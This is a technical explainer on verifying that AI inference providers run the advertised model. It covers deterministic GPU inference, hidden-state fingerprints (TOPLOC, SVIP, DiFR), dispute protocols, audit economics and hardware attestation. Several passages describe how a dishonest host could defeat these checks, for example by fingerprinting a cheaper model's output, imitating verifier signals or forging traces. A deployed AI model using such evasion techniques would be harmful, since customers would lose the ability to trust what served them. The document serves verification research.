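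Running a model again can give a different answer because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A GPU does its arithmetic with small programs called kernels, which split long sums into pieces in whatever way is fastest. The order in which they add numbers changes with the size of the batch, meaning the number of requests processed together, and that depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab found that the same batch of requests gives exactly the same numbers every time. It also found that the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish, which many engineers had assumed was the cause, plays no part in running an ordinary language model.

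The text of the other requests in the batch doesn't seem to affect the response. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, changed it repeatedly and never saw an effect on the request under study. A checker's run can still differ from the original because of the GPU and software differences that Cai and colleagues found.

### Can the provider make its runs repeatable?

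Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order at any batch size, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. The two main open-source inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes based on this idea. A host turns the mode on when it starts the server. Each request can carry its own seed, so random draws also repeat.

The main drawback of making output repeatable is speed. Thinking Machines Lab's test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's version ran about 34% slower on average, and the developers recommended it mainly for debugging. A host also can't easily offer repeatable output only to the customers who want it. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed it forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by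 56%. The slowdown may shrink, since DeepSeek reports little overhead from the repeatable kernels it wrote for its V4 models.

The deterministic modes also don't always give identical results. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta, and according to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, results repeat only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested recent releases of both engines by comparing logits bit by bit. Three of the four deterministic set-ups matched in every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B.

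The most important of those tests for a checker compares decoding with prefill. Decoding is how a provider generates a reply, one token at a time. A checker already has the finished reply, so it can run the prompt and reply through the model in a single pass, called prefill, which is much faster. Qin and colleagues compared the logits from decoding and prefill at 384 positions. For Gemma, three of the set-ups matched at no more than 5 positions, and the fourth matched at 192. Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons they ran across seven models. It decoded faster than vLLM's deterministic mode, but slower than SGLang's and slower than either engine in normal use.

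Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes keeping the fast kernels and recording the conditions of each run. Ordinary vLLM gave identical bits on repeated runs as long as the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size stayed the same, except in an old routine for some quantized weights. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the host would have to log one extra whole number per step. The checker doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a CPU program that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs, and got a full pass through a small Qwen model to match.

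Under this scheme a reply either matches exactly or fails, so a cheating host can't blame a mismatch on rounding. But the host has to disclose its hardware and software in detail, and few hosts do that now. Other researchers accept that honest runs differ slightly, and look for a tolerance that allows for rounding differences but still detects a switch to a cheaper model.

### TOPLOC: fingerprints of the model's internal state

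A model computes the logits for each token from a list of numbers called the last hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. Rounding changes these numbers slightly, while a different model or prompt changes them a great deal. A host could send the lists with the reply, but they take up about 8 kilobytes per token.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to about 8 bytes per token. For every 32 new tokens, the host takes one hidden state and keeps its 128 largest values, which rounding disturbs least. It then fits a polynomial, a formula whose curve passes through all 128 pairs of position and value, because sending the positions separately would take more space than the values themselves. The host sends the polynomial's 128 coefficients at two bytes each, plus a two-byte number that the checker needs to decode the positions, which makes 258 bytes in total.

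The checker runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model and finds the 128 largest values. It then uses the polynomial to get the host's value at each of those positions and compares the two. Where the host had no large value, the polynomial gives an essentially arbitrary number, so a different model fails quickly. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which sets the scale, and a mantissa, which holds the digits. For 16-bit runs, the checker rejects the reply if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas, compared where the exponents match, differ by more than 10 steps on average or 8 at the median, on a scale of 128 steps.

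The team generated replies of 2,048 tokens to 2,000 prompts with four models of 8 to 70 billion weights. The check accepted every reply from the right model and rejected every reply from the other three. It also rejected every reply generated with a hidden prompt telling the model to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid the subject of poverty or praise tacos. It caught every 16-bit run passed off as 32-bit. Changing the GPU, or the software routine for part of the calculation, caused no false alarms.

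A host that wants to save money, however, is more likely to reduce precision from 16 bits to 8 or 4. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit runs, and they think a checker could probably tell them apart reliably only on matching hardware.

A worse gap is that the fingerprint establishes that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A host can write the reply with a small model, run the large model once over the finished text, and send genuine fingerprints, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge. The saving depends on the cost of that single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts prefill at three to five times the speed of decoding. If the small model costs a fifth as much to run as the large one, the host pays 20% of the honest cost to write the reply and another 20% to 33% to fingerprint it, so it still saves about half.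 Ong and colleagues estimate that prefill can be up to 100 times faster than decoding, which would make checking cheaper but also make this cheating more profitable.

### SVIP: a small checker for customers

Checking a TOPLOC fingerprint requires running the whole model, which most customers can't do. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for marketplaces where small hosts rent out spare computing power. The marketplace does the heavy computation once, by training two small neural networks for each large model on offer.

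The host runs the requested model on the customer's prompt and feeds the hidden states into the first small network, which compresses them to 1,024 numbers. The host returns these numbers with the reply. They take up about 4 kilobytes however long the reply is, or about 8 bytes per token for a 500-token reply. The customer's computer runs the second network on the numbers to predict a label, and works out the correct label directly from the prompt. In the simplest version, the label is a list of which words the prompt contains. The marketplace trains the networks only on hidden states from the requested model, so the prediction tends to be wrong if the hidden states came from another model.

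In that simple version, a host can work out the label too and then, without running any language model, search for 1,024 numbers that lead to it. In tests, this worked 99.9% of the time. In the full version, the label also depends on a secret that the marketplace gives to the customer, while the host receives only an encoded form of it.

The researchers tested the check on five requested models with 13 to 70 billion weights. It wrongly failed an honest host on 3.0% to 4.4% of requests and wrongly passed a dishonest one on at most 2.4%. They calculate that checking 30 requests reduces the chance of a wrong verdict to below one in 100,000, assuming that errors are independent and a dishonest host cheats on every request. Each check takes the customer less than a hundredth of a second and about 1.4 gigabytes of GPU memory.

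The six substitutes in these tests were all different models with at most 7 billion weights, not quantized copies of the requested model, so the error rates don't apply to quantization. The 1,024 numbers come from the prompt alone, so a host could read the prompt with the right model and write the reply with one that takes less compute.

A host can also learn to imitate the numbers. With 400 to 800 prompts collected under the same secret, the researchers trained a converter that made a small model's hidden states pass about half the time. They therefore recommend a new secret every 400 to 600 requests. Because a host could pose as a customer and collect secrets, they would also retrain the networks after every 200,000 secrets, or 80 to 120 million requests. Retraining takes under an hour and a half on one GPU.

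### DiFR: checking the random draws

A checker who wants to know which model wrote a reply has to look at how the software picked each token. Many inference engines, including vLLM, do this by adding random noise to the logits and taking the highest total:

t = the token i with the largest ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. The seed determines all the noise, so a checker who knows it can generate the same gᵢ. The draw still looks random to the customer, but the checker can work out which token the host should have drawn, apart from rounding.

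Karvonen and colleagues built their Token-DiFR method on this. The checker runs the prompt and the reply through the model in one pass. At each position it finds the token t̂ that it would have chosen and compares it with the host's token t*:

δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*]).

δ is zero if the two tokens are the same, small if rounding changed the choice between nearly tied tokens, and large if the host's token was never close to being chosen. The checker caps extreme values and averages δ over many tokens. Because the checker feeds the host's own tokens to the model at every step, it can still compare the rest after one differs. The host sends no extra data, but it has to accept a seed from the customer and use a sampling rule that the checker knows.

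The method needs many tokens because copies that are cheaper to run still agree with the original on most of them. At least 97% of tokens matched in honest runs on different GPU set-ups under vLLM, compared with 92% to 93% for 4-bit copies. The table gives detection scores for a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the hardest to check of the three tested, with false alarms kept below 1%. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The "8-bit cache" column covers a host that compresses the model's stored working data on the earlier text.

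| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The checker missed the temperature change because it looked the same as an honest change of GPU. When the checker used the same GPU set-up as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change. The method also detects 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, according to Karvonen and colleagues, whereas the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues mostly missed them.

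The seed also helps a checker catch a simple way of cheating. Without the seed, a checker can still compute how likely the official model was to produce each token and average the results. The team fooled this test by running a 4-bit copy at a slightly lower temperature, which brought the average back to the expected value. The test's detection rate fell almost to chance, but Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still caught the copy.

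At temperature zero there is no noise, so anyone can use the method on an open-weight model without the host's help. In November 2025 the researchers sent 2,000 prompts to each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's looked like the 8-bit version it advertised. Replies from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their gap. A dishonest host could pass such an audit by sending only temperature-zero requests to the genuine model.

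The team's second method, Activation-DiFR, compares hidden states, as TOPLOC does. The host multiplies each hidden state by a random matrix that it shares with the checker, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful. The checker then measures the distance between the host's result and its own. For the same Qwen model, this separated 4-bit copies from honest runs perfectly with 4 tokens. To detect the compressed cache with a score of 0.999, the host had to send about 0.3 bytes per token when its GPU matched the checker's and 7.25 bytes when it didn't. TOPLOC needed 0.56 and 32 bytes, respectively. But Activation-DiFR can barely detect a wrong seed or temperature, and a host can defeat it by running the right model over text that has already been generated. The team recommends using both of its methods where the stakes are high.

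The biggest practical obstacle may be speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model proposes several tokens at a time and the large model accepts or replaces them. It often doubles or triples speed without changing the odds of any reply. But it uses the random numbers differently, and the host would have to record how it arrived at each token. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to check such replies but haven't tested it.

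### How many replies to check

A checker doesn't need to rerun everything. Suppose a host answers a fraction f of requests dishonestly, and a checker picks k replies at random and judges each one without error. A single pick is honest with probability 1 − f, and all k are honest with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The checker therefore catches at least one dishonest reply with probability

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

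For a 95% chance, (1 − f)ᵏ must be at most 0.05, which means

k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f).

If the host cheats on 1% of requests, this gives 298.1, so the checker needs 299 replies. It would need 29 if the host cheats on 10% of requests and 2,995 if it cheats on 0.1%. The number is roughly 3/f, so it grows much more slowly than the 1/q² of black-box testing, and it doesn't depend on how much traffic the host handles. At a few dollars per million tokens, running 299 replies through the model again costs very little.

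The formula assumes that the host can't tell which replies the checker will pick, so the host has to hand over its fingerprints, or at least fix them with a commitment, before the checker draws the sample. Otherwise it could compute honest fingerprints only for the chosen replies. Ong and colleagues suggest having one provider check a random sample of another's work, with payment for work that passes and a penalty for work that fails.

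The formula also assumes perfect checks. Suppose a host sends 1% of its Llama 3.1 70B requests to the much smaller Llama 2 7B, and 299 customers check one request each with SVIP. The requests answered by the 70B model would produce about 9 failures, and those answered by the 7B model about 3. An honest host would also get about 9, give or take 3, so a total of 12 is weak evidence of cheating. Telling the two hosts apart reliably would take roughly 3,500 requests, and the checker would need to know an honest host's failure rate precisely.

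TOPLOC could also raise false alarms, even though it passed all 2,000 honest replies for each model. By the same formula, that result rules out only false-alarm rates above about 0.15%. At that rate, about a third of audits with 299 checks would include at least one false alarm. A checker should therefore treat a single failure as a reason to take a larger sample, or to rerun the reply on hardware that matches the host's.

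### Who can check, and what they have to see

The developer of an open-weight model is well placed to check the hosts that serve it, because it knows how the model should run. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K2, has compared hosts of that model by how they handle calls to outside tools. Some reached only 61% to 72% similarity with Moonshot's reference. That was a coarse statistical comparison, but Moonshot could rerun individual replies if hosts accepted seeds. Anyone else with the weights and enough GPUs, such as a gateway or a large customer, could do the same.

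For a closed model, the developer would have to give a trusted auditor the weights or let the auditor work on the developer's machines. The auditor would still need evidence that customers get the same model. Developers also have good reason to use these methods on their own servers. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the servers from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

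Whoever reruns a reply has to see everything the model read, including the hidden prompt and reasoning. If a single instruction is missing, a genuine reply may fail the check. In the law firm's case, the checker would have to see the forty-page contract, and a spot check of 299 real replies would expose the data of up to 299 customers.

An auditor can avoid this by sending its own requests, at the risk that the host recognises them. Customers can also volunteer their conversations. SVIP needs no outside reader, because the customer does the checking. With the other methods, the host has to show the checker a system prompt that it may be keeping secret from its customers.

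## How do optimistic verification and random audits deter cheating?

Optimistic verification accepts every reply unless someone objects within a set period, so most replies need no extra work. A checker can object after rerunning a reply and getting a different result, but the host can claim that the checker loaded the wrong weights or made the result up. The court or marketplace operator deciding who is right usually has no GPUs for running a large model, so optimistic verification is designed to let a referee settle the dispute with an ordinary computer.

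### How a dispute works

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum proposed the basic procedure for ordinary computer programs. Arbitrum and Optimism, two networks that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, rely on it.

Suppose a host and a challenger run the same open-weight model on the same prompt, with the same seed, and end up with different replies. Each has recorded a trace, meaning the intermediate values at every step, and has sent the referee a commitment to it. They started from the same weights and the same prompt, so there must be a first step at which their traces diverge. The referee finds it as follows:

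1. It asks both sides for a hash of their state halfway through the reply. If the hashes match, the first difference lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first half.
2. It repeats the question within that half, then within a quarter, and so on. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, ten rounds find the token where the traces part.
3. Producing one token takes up to about 5,000 operators, which are single operations on large tables of numbers, such as one matrix multiplication. Another 13 rounds find the first operator whose outputs differ although its inputs agree.
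4. The referee recomputes that operator and rejects the side that got it wrong.

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) shorten the search by having each side send up to about a hundred hashes at once, since hashes are tiny. They also found that the referee often doesn't need to do any arithmetic. If the two sides describe the operator differently, the referee looks up the model's published design. If they disagree about an input, such as a weight, it asks for a Merkle proof that the value belongs to the agreed starting state. It has to compute only when the inputs agree and the outputs don't, and that takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

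If at least one side is honest, the referee accepts the honest result. If both are dishonest and disagree, it exposes one of them but may accept the other's wrong answer. If they agree on a false answer, there is no dispute for the referee to resolve.

### Three ways to make honest results comparable

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) was one of the early systems of this kind for AI models. Its referee was a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, and it could practically execute only a single processor instruction. The parties therefore had to translate the whole model into instructions for a simple simulated processor and search for the one instruction in dispute. The simulated processor could address only 4 GB of memory, but a Llama model with 7 billion weights needed about 26 GB. It also couldn't use a GPU, which made disputes very slow.

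They solved this by searching in two phases. The parties first look for the disputed operator, running the model at full speed on whatever hardware they have. They then translate only that operator into processor instructions and search again. The simulated machine fetches each piece of data when it needs it, so the model no longer has to fit in its memory. This let the team run the 7-billion-weight model on a PC with 32 GB of memory and no GPU. To make honest results match exactly, they used fixed-point numbers and arithmetic emulated in software. Fixed-point numbers can slightly reduce accuracy, so a host using them isn't serving exactly the model that the developer released.

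Arun and colleagues kept ordinary floating-point numbers and, like Thinking Machines Lab, fixed the order of the additions. Their software, RepOps, lets the GPU work on many entries of a matrix at once but adds the terms of each entry in a fixed order. Unlike vLLM's repeatable mode, it gives bit-for-bit identical results on different GPUs, as long as they follow the same rounding standard.

The slowdown depends on the GPU. A Llama model with 1 billion weights took 58% longer per run on an NVIDIA A100 and 218% longer on the smaller T4. With 8 billion weights, the overhead was 98% on an A100 with more memory. The customer also has to pay at least two providers to do the same work, so the total is roughly 3.2 times the normal cost for the smaller model on the A100 and 4 times for the larger one. These measurements used 32-bit numbers on a single GPU, while commercial hosts commonly use 16 bits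 or fewer and spread large models over several GPUs.

Random audits would remove most of the duplicate work, because a second provider would run only the requests that the auditor picks. They wouldn't remove the 58% or 98% overhead, because the host doesn't know which requests the auditor will pick and has to run all of them with the slower operators.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, avoid that overhead by tolerating small differences. They ran each model on 50 inputs across four types of GPU, measured how much each operator's output varied between machines, and set each operator's limit at three times its largest variation. In a dispute, the search looks for the first part of the model where the host's numbers differ from the challenger's by more than the limits. At the last operator, the challenger can have the result tested against the worst rounding error that the arithmetic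 standard permits. If the result passes this looser test, a small committee recomputes the operator and votes on whether the result is within the measured limits.

The committee is there because the worst-case limits for language models are 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured ones. Yao and colleagues simulated a host that knows all the limits and spreads tiny errors through the model to change the next word. The host succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model under the worst-case limits. It never succeeded under the measured limits, even after the team loosened them threefold.

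The scheme slows the host by 0.3%, and in a dispute the challenger does between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one pass through the model. The experiments on Qwen covered only a single next token. In a dispute over a whole reply, the parties would first have to find the disputed token, and they would need a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing between nearly tied tokens.

Tolerance also has drawbacks. The vote is reliable only if most of the committee is honest, which is a stronger requirement than having one honest party. A new GPU or software version can push honest results past the limits, so someone has to measure the limits again. The team saw no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs per model, but that rules out only false-alarm rates above about 0.3%.

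### How large must the penalty be?

A referee's verdict deters a host only if the host loses more when an audit catches it than it gains when none does. Let g be what the host saves on each dishonest reply, p the probability that someone audits that reply, and S the host's net loss if they do. Assuming that an audit always recognises a dishonest reply, the host makes on average

(1 − p)g − pS

by cheating on it. Cheating therefore loses money if

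S > g(1 − p)/p.

If the host saves $0.002 per reply by cheating and auditors check one reply in 1,000, the penalty S must exceed $0.002 × 0.999 / 0.001, or about $2.

The condition does not depend on how often the host cheats. A host that cheats on only 1% of requests is harder to catch, as the spot-check formula shows, but it also saves only a hundredth as much as one that cheats on every request, so it profits no more per dishonest reply.

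Yao and colleagues derive a similar condition that allows for mistakes, in which the penalty must exceed the saving divided by the chance of detection minus the rate of false accusations. The required penalty rises quickly when detection is weak. If an audit recognises only one dishonest reply in 100, the $2 penalty becomes about $200.

The condition also covers only hosts that cheat to save money. If altering the summary of one contract is worth $10,000 to someone, then at the same audit rate the penalty would have to be nearly $10 million. An intruder who alters replies pays nothing, because the penalty falls on the host.

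### Who pays, and who keeps checking?

In both opML and TAO, the host puts down a deposit before taking on work and loses money from that deposit if a challenger proves a reply false. Challengers also put down deposits, which discourages frivolous disputes. In TAO, a successful challenger receives a share of the host's penalty.

The deposit has to grow with the host's traffic. Suppose a host cheats on a million requests before anyone collects a penalty, and saves $2,000. A single $2 deposit would not deter it. Auditors would check about 1,000 of those replies, and the deposit has to cover about $2 for each, or about $2,000 in total.

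An established API company caught cheating would more likely pay contract damages or lose customers than forfeit a deposit. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) suggests another arrangement, in which customers pay only for replies that pass a check. Withholding payment is a weak penalty by itself. If a reply sells for $0.01 and cheating saves $0.002, a host caught cheating is only $0.008 worse off than an honest one, so auditors would have to check at least one reply in five to make cheating unprofitable.

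These systems also need at least one honest checker. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten checkers has a 50% chance of being dishonest, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. This assumes the checkers are independent, but Arun and colleagues warn that providers may collude or share a fault, for example because they rent from the same data center, in which case ten may be hardly better than one.

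An honest checker may also stop checking. Conway and colleagues describe this as a game between one host and one checker. If the host never cheats, the checker spends money rerunning replies and never earns a reward, so it has no reason to continue. Once it stops, the host can cheat safely. In the equilibrium of the game, neither side behaves consistently. The host cheats at random with probability

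C/(R + L),

where C is the cost of checking a reply, R is the reward for catching a false one, and L is what the checker loses if a false one goes through. With C = $0.001, R = $2 and L = 0, the host cheats on one reply in 2,000. The host's penalty does not appear in this formula. A larger penalty leads the checker to check less often, and cheating declines only if the checker's reward rises as well.

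opML's remedy is an "attention challenge", which gives checkers a reason to do the work even when every reply is honest. The host first publishes a hash of its result combined with its own address, and keeps the result back. Each checker combines the result it has computed with its own address, hashes them, and must respond if the hash falls below a threshold. A checker who hasn't run the model can't tell whether it has to respond, and loses a deposit if it should have responded and didn't. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of having to respond, times the deposit, exceeds the cost of checking.

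In Conway and colleagues' example, the chance is 0.1%, the deposit is $1 and checking costs $0.001, which is the break-even point. Transaction fees and interest on the deposit come to about $0.002 per request, twice the estimated cost of the inference itself. The remedy also requires honest parties to get bit-for-bit identical results, so it would not work with TAO's tolerances.

Yao and colleagues rely on random audits instead, and pay the committee from customers' fees even when it finds nothing wrong. This gives committee members a steady income, but a lazy member could take the fee and approve the reply without computing anything. The organiser could guard against this by sending the committee some replies it knows to be false.

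### What can replace the second copy of a closed model?

Verde, opML and TAO all need a second party that can run the model. A closed model's developer may refuse to share the weights even with a trusted auditor, in which case the developer has to produce the evidence itself.

Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE for this situation. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model. While answering each request, it logs data on how the model chose each token and sends a commitment to the log with the reply. The log takes at most about 1 KB per token for the largest open-weight models. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. As soon as a reply arrives, the auditor reveals itself and demands a proof.

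To produce the proof, the provider reruns the committed model at 32-bit precision, forcing it to follow the tokens in the log. At each token, the software measures the distance, from 0 to 1, between the probabilities used to choose the original token and the probabilities from the 32-bit run. The auditor sees the distribution of distances but not the model's weights. With the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens in honest 16-bit runs, 1.7% in 8-bit runs, and 11% when the provider had used the 8-billion-weight version.

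A reply fails if too many of its tokens have large distances. The check caught only 1.3% to 10.3% of replies from 8-bit copies, depending on the model and the type of question, but 42% to 99% of those from smaller models. Even a low detection rate can be enough because the auditor can send many requests. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of the dishonest replies, an average of one audit in 1,000 will detect cheating, so about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of detecting it at least once.

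Guo and colleagues propose 3,000 audits a day and would accuse a provider only after more than three failures. They estimate that an honest reply has a less than one in 100,000 chance of failing, but they extrapolated this from a few thousand honest replies, all of which passed. A sample of that size can only rule out failure rates above roughly 0.1%. At 0.1%, an honest provider would have about three failures a day, the same as the cheating provider in the example.

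Logging reduces the provider's throughput by 0.3% to 1%. Proving a reply takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, so 3,000 proofs a day take at most as long as 2.7 million replies. That is 0.3% of the work of a provider that answers a billion requests a day, but it would be a larger share of a small host's work. The prototype runs the check inside a secure area of a CPU, so the auditor has to trust the chip's maker.

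The proof also covers the token count, which black-box tests cannot check. Guo and colleagues argue that padding the count with dummy tokens amounts to running a different model, so the distances would reveal it, but they did not test this.

The penalty for a large provider would have to be considerable. If it diverts a tenth of a billion daily requests and saves $0.002 on each, it makes $200,000 a day. At the detection rate in the example, it has about a two-in-three chance of going undetected each day, so it would make about $600,000 on average before being accused. This assumes that the provider can't recognise the auditor. The auditor identifies itself whenever it asks for a proof, so it would probably need a steady supply of new accounts.

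Anchuri and colleagues check a random sample of the computation, as Song's FlashProve-Next does, and do not rerun the model. The provider commits to the weights in advance, and for each reply commits to the trace, here the value of every neuron in the network. The client picks a random neuron in the output layer. The provider discloses its value, the values of the neurons that feed into it and the weights between them, with Merkle proofs, and the client checks the sum. The client then picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

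The client follows a path because related models are nearly identical in their early layers, so a check on one random neuron could easily pass. A path also ends at the input, which the client already knows. On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, Anchuri and colleagues compared their method with zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole computation cryptographically:

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
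| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 milliseconds | 388 seconds |
| Size of proof | 3.4 MB | 183 KB |
| Time to check | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |

Cryptographic proofs are secure because forging one would require solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Anchuri and colleagues rely instead on an assumption about neural networks called trace separation. It holds that if two models give clearly different outputs, their internal values must also differ in enough places for a random path to include a difference. They haven't proved this, but it was true in their experiments. Even between Llama 2 and its chat version, whose weights are very similar, the average gap ranged from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. They leave quantized models to future work.

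Trace separation protects against a provider that runs another model and commits to that model's real trace, but it offers little protection against one that forges a trace. A forger could alter a single neuron in a layer of N, and a random path would pass through that neuron with probability 1/N. Llama 2 has layers 4,096 neurons wide, so one path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching this forgery. A 95% chance of catching it in a single reply would take about 12,300 paths, or some 40 GB of proofs if the paths shared no data. Anchuri and colleagues tried other forgeries, using optimisation to search for internal values that fit a false output, and none passed.

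Even a low chance of detection may deter cheating. If the client checks one path for every reply, the chance of detection is 1/4,096, and a penalty of a little over $8 makes a forgery that saves $0.002 unprofitable.

As with Sable, the main problem for closed models is that every proof discloses some of the weights. About half of each 3.4 MB proof is weights and their Merkle proofs, and the whole model is 14 GB at 16 bits, so ten thousand proofs could reveal more than half of the model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest wrapping only the sampled path in a zero-knowledge proof. They expect this to be faster than proving the whole run, but they haven't built it.

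## How does secure hardware attest which model answered?

A provider can run the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the provider can't reach into. Before sending anything, the customer can check the attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the running software. Nobody has to rerun the model to check a reply, and the weights can stay secret, but the customer has to trust the chip makers. Cai and colleagues found most black-box tests weak and consider TEEs the most robust defence against a provider that swaps models in software.

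### From the chip to the reply

Cloud services usually run programs in virtual machines, which are computers simulated on a shared physical server. The hypervisor, the software that manages these machines, can normally read everything in their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that prevent this. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that the processor encrypts a protected machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and detects any attempt to alter that memory or restore old contents.

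When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software the machine starts with. Chips differ in the details, but in outline the processor takes the pieces c₁, c₂ and so on in order and computes

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, cᵢ),

where H is a hash function and m₀ is zero. The pieces include the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), a small starting file system, and the kernel command line, which is a line of settings that the kernel reads as it starts. The last value is the measurement. If the host changes one character of the command line, it gets a different measurement.

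The processor puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a secret key that the host cannot extract by normal means. The chip maker has issued a certificate for that key, so anyone can check that a genuine Intel or AMD chip signed the report.

A language model runs mostly on a GPU, which has its own memory outside the processor's protection. Recent NVIDIA GPUs therefore have a confidential mode, in which the GPU starts in a protected state, encrypts its link to the processor, and signs a report about its own firmware and settings. Current GPUs also encrypt their links to each other. The customer can check the GPU's report alongside the processor's, or let the software in the virtual machine check it, since the processor's report already covers that software.

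Suppose the law firm wants to send its contract to such a server. The firm's software would make these checks:

1. It sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and looks for it in the report. An old report would not contain it.
2. It checks the signatures and follows the certificates back to the chip makers, making sure that they have not revoked any.
3. It compares the measurement with the expected one, which somebody has calculated by building the same software from public source code.
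4. It checks that the report contains a hash of the server's encryption key.

Without the check on the encryption key, a dishonest host could keep one genuine machine to produce reports and answer customers from another. The software in the protected machine therefore creates its own pair of keys after starting. It gives the processor a short value to include in the signed report, for example

d = H(K, n),

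where K is the public key and n is the nonce. The firm uses K to set up an encrypted connection. The matching private key never leaves the protected memory, so only the measured machine can read the contract or send a reply over that connection. A gateway can forward the encrypted traffic, but if it decrypts the traffic to read or reformat the prompt, the firm's guarantee no longer reaches the model's server.

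### Why the measurement does not identify the model

The measurement covers the software present at launch, but the server reads the weights from a disk afterwards, so two machines with the same measurement can load different models. For example, a host could start the approved software with a disk containing a 4-bit copy of the model. Every check on the law firm's list would still pass, because the firm would be connected to a genuine chip running the right program.

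One remedy is to put the weights in the image that the processor measures at launch, but the host then needs a separate image for every model. Cai and colleagues suggest that the inference program could instead hash the weights before using them. The program has to be open source so that outsiders can check that it does this, but the weights can stay private. If the measured software includes the expected hash, the processor's signature covers the weights indirectly.

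### Modelwrap

Tinfoil's Modelwrap implements this idea. The root hash of the Merkle tree described earlier serves as a public commitment to the model. Tinfoil writes this hash into the kernel command line, which the processor measures, so different weights would produce a different measurement.

A Linux feature called dm-verity enforces the commitment. Whenever the inference engine reads a block of weights, dm-verity checks the block against the root in the command line and returns an error instead of the data if they don't match. The engine needs no changes. Android phones have checked their system files this way since 2013.

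The server has to check the weights every time it reads them from disk, because the host controls the disk. If the server checked their signature once and loaded them later, the host could swap the files in between.

A customer checks that the measurement in the attestation matches Tinfoil's published configuration, which contains the root hash. Anyone can rebuild an open-weight model's package from the files on Hugging Face and compare root hashes, so the check links those files to the machine that sent the reply.

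The guarantee still depends on what the measured software does with the weights. If the program fetched a second model over the network and used it for some replies, its attestation would still be valid, and outsiders would have to find this in the source code. Some inference engines can also quantize weights as they load them, so the measured files have to include the engine's settings. A hidden prompt that the server fetches after launch would not be measured either, just like unchecked weights.

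Modelwrap is open source, so outsiders can test the packaging and the hashes. The performance figures come from Tinfoil, which reports that reading the weights from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the checks on, a delay that typically occurs once, when the server starts. It says replies run at full speed after that, which is plausible because dm-verity acts only on disk reads. Tinfoil also says it has seen no other provider offer such a strong guarantee, but it is a vendor describing its own market.

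### Releasing the key to secret weights

Attestation can also protect a developer that wants other companies to host its closed-weight model. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the procedure. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the host, and gives the decryption key to a key broker, a server that runs in its own TEE. The developer also gives the broker a list of the software allowed to receive the key.

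When the host starts a serving machine, the machine sends its attestation to the broker. The broker makes much the same checks as the law firm would and releases the key if the software is on the list. The machine then decrypts the weights in protected memory. The host stores the files and runs the machine but cannot read the model.

The company, which sells this kind of system, found that a launch measurement was too coarse to tell apart programs on the same machine. Each of its machines runs several programs that start after launch, so they all share one attestation, and any of them could have collected a key meant for another. The company therefore had to give each program an identity that the signed report could include. In its system, even the right program doesn't get the key if it starts with the wrong settings.

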